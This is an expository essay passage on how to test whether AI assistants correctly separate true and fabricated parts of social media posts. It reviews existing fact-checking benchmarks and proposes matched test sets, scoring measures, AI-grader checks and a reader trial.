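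None of this determines the order of the reply. A model could meet a general requirement to be truthful with the partnership first or the photo first, and in two sentences or ten. The revision also removed most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz criticises many of the new ones for having obvious answers and so teaching little about difficult cases. A post that is half right would be a better example than most of them.

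Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec mainly sets rules of action. For these posts, a rule such as "correct false premises" is easy to check, but a model could follow it and still fail to confirm the partnership. A model with an honest character should take into account the impression its whole reply leaves, which is closer to what the user needs but harder to test.

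Written guidance also describes how a developer wants its models to behave, and the models don't always follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI reports overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s for later GPT-5 models in its own evaluations. Those scores average over everything the Spec covers, from dangerous requests to writing quality, so a model could score well and still answer the iPhone Duo question badly.

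## Testing whether an assistant does this well

Most public fact-checking tests that use posts with pictures give each post one correct verdict. An assistant can do well on such a test without confirming the true part of a post, so a test for posts that mix true and false content has to score each part separately.

### What existing tests measure

AVerImaTeC is a set of 1,297 claims from professional fact-checks that combine text and images. In a competition that Cao and colleagues organised around it, each system had to give one of four verdicts on each claim (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting/cherry-picking) and submit its evidence. A verdict counted only if the system had found at least 30% of the evidence that human annotators had listed for the claim. The test claims have about three pieces of evidence each, so finding one was often enough. The winning system scored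 0.5455, giving the right verdict with adequate evidence for 192 of the 352 test claims. The organisers' baseline scored 0.1136.

The verdicts are very unbalanced. "Refuted" is the right answer for 95.3% of the training claims and 78.1% of the test claims (275 of 352). The evidence rule gives no points for guessing "refuted" without evidence, but a system that found adequate evidence for every claim, ignored it and always answered "refuted" would score 0.78, far above the winner. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026), which describes the third-place system, calls the official score problematic for judging systems in real use because of this imbalance.

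The test includes too few claims with the verdicts that matter most for mixed posts. Only about seven are labelled "conflicting/cherry-picking", and the winning system scored on two of them while every other system scored on none. About 21 are labelled "not enough evidence". The baseline scored on about four of these, more than any team, and the winner scored on none. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a system handles half-truths well, because the shoe post would probably count as "refuted" and a system would get full marks without mentioning the partnership.

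M4FC, the collection by Geng and colleagues, comes closer because it labels whether an image is fake separately from whether the claim is true. The two labels measure different things. Telling GPT-4o mini which images were fake did not improve its F1 score on the verdicts (69.7, compared with 71.9 without that help). Telling it what each image originally showed, and where and when, raised the score to 88.9. But M4FC allows only "true" or "false" as a verdict and leaves out the 27 claims that fact-checkers had rated as mixed or unverified.

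In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) kept the original social media post with each claim, which is closer to what a user would show an assistant. They took their verdicts from Snopes and merged "mostly true", "mixture" and "mostly false" into one label, so the data no longer show how much of a post was true. They also set aside all 218 mixed and outdated cases for future research, so the main scores cover only posts labelled true, false or unproven.

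### Tests that look at more than one part

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann et al., 2026) scores several properties of a claim separately: whether its images are authentic, whether they show what the post says they show, whether the text is true, and whether it leaves out important context. This suits mixed posts much better, but the procedure stops as soon as it finds a misused image or a false statement. For the shoe post, it would record that the photo does not show a real product and stop before checking the partnership. The overall score is also just the worst of the separate scores, excluding image authenticity.

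Unlike most collections, VeriTaS contains many true claims. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks behind it concerned acceptable claims, so the researchers had AI models write corrected versions of false ones until half the collection was acceptable. The results showed that two models were much more likely to doubt something true than to accept something false, a bias that tests made up of false claims can't detect. With web search, GPT-5.2's average squared error was 0.544 on acceptable claims and 0.166 on flawed ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.643 and 0.132. Claude Opus 4.6 was about equally accurate on both, at 0.161 and 0.202. Newer models have since replaced all three.

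*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) is the best existing example of labelling every part, although it labels AI answers rather than posts. It uses 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. People labelled whether each claim was true on a stated date and how important it was to the question. All six models tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but got only 67.0% of the claims that directly answered the question right, while three models with almost the same overall accuracy got 70% to 71% right. An overall score can therefore hide mistakes about what the user asked.

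### A matched set of posts

A better test would use four versions of a post about each of several real events, combining a true or false statement with an authentic or altered photo. One event could be a partnership announcement where Aldermoor and Pellin's chief executives posed for a photo.

| Text | Photo | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Aldermoor and Pellin are now partners" | The genuine photo | The partnership and the photo are both real |
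| "Aldermoor and Pellin are now partners" | The same photo with a watch-faced shoe added | The partnership is real, but someone added the shoe |
| "Aldermoor has bought Pellin" | The genuine photo | There was no purchase, and the photo shows the partnership announcement |
| "Aldermoor has bought Pellin" | The same photo with the shoe added | There was no purchase, and someone added the shoe |

An assistant that calls everything fake, or one that calls everything real, judges both the statement and the photo correctly in only one of the four versions. An assistant that checks only the photo or only the text, and applies the result to the whole post, gets two of the four right. An assistant that has learned to call every post partly true fails on the versions that are entirely true or entirely false.

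The four versions can also show whether true text makes an assistant more likely to accept a fake picture, which was one possible explanation for the errors in Full Fact's trial. If an assistant accepts the altered photo in 40% of the posts with true text and 25% of those with false text, the true text raised its error rate by 15 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' pairs of genuine and fabricated pictures of the same event vary only the image, so they can't separate this effect from general difficulty in spotting fakes.

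Each version needs at least three questions, asked in separate conversations. One should be neutral, such as "Is this real?" Another should assume too much, such as "Why are they putting watches in shoes?", and a third too little, such as "Why are these companies pretending to work together?" Comparing the answers would measure how much a false premise changes the verdict. Only five of the 85 questions (5.9%) in Niwa and colleagues' collection are leading.

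The set should also include claims that nobody can settle yet, such as a claim made before the iPhone Duo went on sale that its fold would wear badly. It needs posts that are true but misleading too, like the political claims with missing context that Tang and colleagues collected. With 100 events, four versions of each and three questions per version, an assistant would give 1,200 answers before these additions.

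### Finding posts that nobody has checked

The test should use events that are only a few days old, so that no fact-check exists and the answer isn't in any model's training data. A researcher can take a company's announcement from that morning, alter its photo and give both versions to the assistants the same day. The researcher should not post the altered photo online, since that would create the kind of fake the test is about.

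When researchers make their own fakes, an assistant may be able to spot them from how the files were produced. If every altered photo comes from one image generator, the assistant can pass by looking for that company's watermark. If the genuine photos are untouched files from a press office, it can pass by noticing which photos have been saved again. Researchers should use several editing tools, including some that leave no watermark, and save all the photos in the same way. Text can have the same problem. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write true claims for their collection, those claims averaged 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real claims, and contained more names. A model could learn to recognise the true claims by their length.

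Rothermel and colleagues warn that purely synthetic claims lack the variety and realism of real misinformation. A test should therefore include a second set of posts that people have questioned online, collected before any fact-checker published a verdict. These posts can't be arranged in sets of four, but they show whether results from the matched set hold for real posts. Some should be genuine posts that look suspicious, like the photo of Mitch McConnell in July.

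### Labelling every part

At least three people should first agree on a list of the claims in each post, including what the picture shows and what the post implies. Without seeing the others' labels, each person should then mark every claim true, false or unknown as of a fixed date, record the evidence, and decide whether the claim is central to the question. The date matters because an answer about the iPhone Duo's screen that was correct on 11 September was out of date by the end of October.

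The report on the test should say how often the labellers agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading, since people choosing at random between two labels will agree half the time. One common correction, Randolph's kappa, is

κ = (A − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

where A is the share of cases in which two people agree and k is the number of labels. A kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than random choice would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. The kappa for verdicts in AVerImaTeC is 0.74, according to Geng and colleagues. With four labels, this means that two people agreed about 81% of the time.

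Tests should report agreement on labels separately for each kind of content, because images are harder to label than text. When people checked the AI-assigned labels in VeriTaS, they agreed with 97.8% of the labels for the truth of the text but only 72.8% of those for the authenticity of the images. Rothermel and colleagues found many unclear cases, such as an unedited screenshot that contains a fake picture. For mixed posts, it would help to tell labellers to ignore changes that don't affect a claim, such as an added news agency logo, and to describe any other changes to the picture instead of only marking it authentic or fake.

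Trained labellers are worth the extra money. Geng and colleagues paid people online to review labels that GPT-4o had extracted from fact-checks, and excluded 33 of the 79 for failing attention checks. On average, both reviewers accepted only about 76% of the labels, but the researchers checked the whole test set themselves and found mistakes in just 0.7%, so most of the supposed errors were the reviewers' own. Niwa and colleagues used three professional annotators, for about $7.50 per claim. Two more people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of truth labels agreed 94% of the time.

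### What to count

No single number describes a good answer to a mixed post. These five measures cover the main ways in which an answer can go wrong:

- Fabricated parts caught: the share of fabricated parts that the answer clearly says are false.
- Real parts confirmed: the share of real parts that the answer clearly says are true. Silence does not count, because readers may take it either way.
- Unsupported additions: the number of new statements per 100 answers that are false or that nobody can verify, such as an invented motive for making the fake.
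- Correct "unknown" answers: the share of unknown parts that the answer says are unknown, and the share of all its "unknown" answers that are right.
- Brier score: the average squared difference between the assistant's stated probabilities and the truth.

Claims that an assistant adds need a separate count because it can judge every part of a post correctly and still invent something. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of AI answers about places, offers a useful method. It splits each answer into single claims, separates those based on the supplied document from those the model added, and sorts the additions into correct outside knowledge and hallucinations. An assistant should not lose points for adding the correct date of the partnership announcement, but it should lose points for naming the fake's creator without evidence.

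A test needs two figures for "unknown" answers, the share of unproven posts that the assistant recognises and the share of its "unknown" answers that are right. An assistant could get a perfect result on the first by answering "unknown" every time. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini without evidence, it recognised 49% of the unproven posts, but its F1 score implies that only about 8% of its "unproven" answers were right. With evidence, it recognised only 31% of the unproven posts, but about 24% of its "unproven" answers were right. Someone who looked only at the first figure would conclude that evidence made the model worse.

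For N component claims, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the assistant gives that claim i is true, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. An assistant that is 90% sure of the partnership adds 0.01 to the sum, since the partnership is real. If it is also 90% sure that the shoe exists, it adds 0.81. Saying 50% adds 0.25 either way. Claims that nobody can settle yet have no value of oᵢ, so the researcher should leave them out or wait until the answer is known.

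The researcher should ask for the probabilities after the assistant has answered, because few users would want a number beside every claim. Scoring real and fabricated parts separately also makes sense. If two-thirds of the parts are real, an assistant can say "67%" about every one of them and score 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying "50%", without having checked anything. The separate scores would be 0.11 for real parts and 0.44 for fabricated ones, which makes it obvious that the assistant isn't telling them apart.

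### Two assistants compared

Suppose a test has 100 posts, each with one fabricated part and two real parts. Assistant A calls everything fake. Assistant B checks each part, catches 90 of the 100 fabrications and confirms 180 of the 200 real parts. When B misses a fabrication, it accepts the whole post.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole posts correctly called fake | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
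| Fabricated parts caught | 100% | 90% |
| Real parts confirmed | 0% | 90% |
| Average of the two shares | 50% | 90% |

A scores higher on whole-post accuracy, 100 to 90, although it has told users 200 false things. B scores higher on the average of the two shares, 90% to 50%. This average is the balanced accuracy that Yu and colleagues used for image detectors, applied to the parts of a post. It weights fabricated and real parts equally even though there are twice as many real ones, and an assistant that calls everything real would also get 50%.

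Equal weight will not suit every purpose. A bank testing an assistant that warns customers about fake shops might care much more about the fabrications B missed. If it gave the first share three times the weight of the second, A would score 75% and B would still score 90%. A would overtake B only if catching a fabrication counted more than nine times as much as confirming a real part. Publishing both shares lets readers choose their own weights.

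If the photo is always the fabricated part of these 100 posts, an assistant could average 100% across the two shares by replying "the photo is fake but the story is real" every time, without examining the posts. On the matched sets, the same reply would be right about both the text and the photo in only one version out of four.

### How much of the result is chance

Another 100 posts would give slightly different results. The standard error of a share p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For B's 90 fabrications out of 100, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 84% to 96%. The difference between A and B on real parts is much too large to be due to chance. But if a third assistant caught 86 fabrications, this test could not show that B was better at catching them.

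Treating the 200 real parts as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points. This is probably too low, because the two real parts of a post are not independent. If B wrongly treats Aldermoor and Pellin as unconnected, it will probably reject both the partnership and the date of its announcement, so one mistake counts twice. If B always got both parts right or both wrong, the test would have only 100 independent cases and the standard error would be 3 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two parts, it would be 2.6 points.

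The four versions of a matched post are connected in the same way, as are the three questions about each version, so the 1,200 answers contain much less information than 1,200 unrelated ones. A bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole events. A computer draws 100 events at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers about each event together, and recalculates the scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the scores vary. Niwa and colleagues resampled their 85 questions this way 10,000 times, instead of treating their claims as independent.

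A more precise test needs more posts, around 385 independent ones to measure a share of about 90% to within 3 points either way. If each post has three parts and labels cost what Niwa and colleagues paid, labeling them would cost about $8,700, and image checks could add to that. Running the assistants costs much less. Ullrich and Drchal paid an average of $0.013 per claim for their model's answers, and at that rate answers for 385 posts would cost about $5.

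### When an AI grades the answers

A grader has to read each answer and decide whether it accepts, rejects or ignores each part of the post, or calls it unknown. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually use an AI model as the grader. The grader should receive the human labels and decide only what the answer claims, which is much easier than deciding what is true.

There are good reasons to keep the job that simple. In the AVerImaTeC competition, an AI model graded how well each system's evidence matched the human evidence. Cao and colleagues then asked people to grade a sample. On how fully the systems' evidence covered the human evidence, two people's grades correlated at 0.50, but the AI model's grades and people's correlated at only 0.31. For the winning team, the AI model's grades were almost unrelated to people's (0.06). That team had submitted only text, which people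 often considered enough even when the human evidence also included a picture.

Formatting can also affect the score. Ullrich and Drchal's score on the practice claims rose from 0.31 to 0.39 when they submitted each piece of evidence as a question with its answer instead of the answer alone. An assistant's score could therefore depend as much on how it lays out a reply as on what it gets right.

A grader that judges truth for itself may also be biased toward accepting the answer it is grading. Niwa and colleagues asked models whether a passage of evidence supported a claim, then added the full AI answer that the claim came from. One small open model called 54% of claims supported without the answer and 93% with it, despite instructions to judge only the claim. The judgments of the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed much less.

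Before evaluators rely on an AI grader, two people should grade a few hundred of the same answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. Evaluators should compare the AI's grades with the human grades separately for each kind of answer, because an AI can overuse the "mixed" category, as it did in Wack and Warren's study. Small grading errors also make good and bad assistants look more alike. If the grader mistakes 5% of confirmations for rejections and 5% of rejections for confirmations, B's score on the real parts falls from 90% to 86%, and A's rises from 0% to 5%.

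### Leaked answers and tuning to the test

An assistant that finds a published fact-check can copy the verdict. Cao and colleagues therefore removed fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim from the evidence they supplied. Xu and colleagues blocked major fact-checking sites and anything dated on or after the day of the fact-check. These filters can miss a news report that repeats the verdict, or a page with the wrong date.

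Searching can also lead an assistant to the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: the search results may reveal the name of the test or a question's identifier, a page may reproduce the question's context, or a page may give the answer. Researchers who log every search and every page opened can find these cases and report scores that exclude them.

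Models may also remember old claims from training. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without web search and found that their average squared error rose from about 0.6 for claims published before their training data ended to more than 0.8 for later ones. In the AVerImaTeC results, most teams did better on claims from after January 2025, but their systems had evidence to read, and Cao and colleagues suggest that there was more of it for recent events. Only 22 claims were that recent, so the winner's 73% on them has a margin of error of about 19 points.

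It is better to ask each question twice, as Full Fact did, once before any fact-check appears and once after, than to block fact-checks. Blocking them would make the test less realistic, because a good assistant should use them when they exist. The first result shows how well the assistant investigates, and the second shows whether it finds and uses fact-checks. The second result will also show if the assistant learns from the fact-check that the photo is fake and then starts denying that the partnership is real.

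A model can learn the post writer's habits, such as always altering an object on a table, so the number of parts and the position of the fabrication should vary. Developers will also tune their models to any test that becomes well known, so most of the posts should stay private, with new ones every few months. VeriTaS adds 1,000 claims each quarter for about $660 in fees for AI models and other services. But its labels come from existing fact-checks, so this method can't supply posts that nobody has checked.

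Researchers can check for some shortcuts by giving a model only the text of each post, without search, and asking it to guess whether the photo is fake. If the model does better than chance on the matched sets, the wording contains clues to the answer.

### A trial on people

An answer could score perfectly on all these measures and still confuse readers. Only an experiment can show what people believe after reading the answer.

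The trial would use several real posts that each add invented claims to a real but little-known partnership or product. Invented companies like Aldermoor and Pellin would not work, because the researchers would then be confirming a partnership that doesn't exist. Participants would read a post and rate how likely each of its claims is to be true, from 0% to 100%. The claims would include the real one, the fabricated one, the implied one and one whose truth nobody knows yet.

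A computer would then assign each person at random to one of four groups:

1. No answer from an assistant
2. A blanket dismissal: "This is fake. You can ignore it."
3. A correction of the photo alone: "The photo is AI-generated."
4. A separated answer that rejects the photo and the product, confirms the partnership and says what is unknown

Everyone would rate the same claims again immediately and a week later, without seeing the answer again. The test needs a group with no answer because seeing a claim several times may itself change people's ratings. The third group would show whether readers take silence about the rest of the post as confirmation. The week's delay matters because the effects of a warning can disappear in that time.

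Suppose people initially give the partnership a 60% chance of being real and the product a 50% chance. After the dismissal, the figures might be 30% and 10%, and after the separated answer, 90% and 10%. Both answers would reduce belief in the product equally, but discernment, the difference between the two figures, would be 20 points after the dismissal and 80 after the separated answer. These figures are invented, and the real effects could be much smaller.

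The trial needs about 392 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. If a fifth of them don't return after a week, it has to start with 490 per group, or 1,960 across four groups. Using several posts keeps the result from depending on one unusual example, but ratings by the same person are not independent of each other, just as parts of the same post are not.

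Asking people to rate the partnership may remind them that it could be real. To test whether answering the questions changes later beliefs, the researchers could have an extra group skip the first round of ratings. A week later, before showing the list of claims, they could ask everyone to describe in their own words what they remember about the two companies. Someone who writes "they made a shoe with a watch in it" has kept the false belief, whatever rating she gives afterwards.

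The final session should also include a few unrelated true and false posts, to see whether the dismissal has made people more doubtful in general. Participants would learn which claims were false only after that session, since telling them earlier would spoil the last measurement. The posts should therefore be about things like shoes and phones, where believing something false for a week does little harm.

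The researchers should decide in advance what result would count against separated answers. The most important such result would be that people who read a separated answer were more likely to keep believing in the product than people who read the dismissal. In that case, confirming the partnership would do harm, and the trial would show how much.
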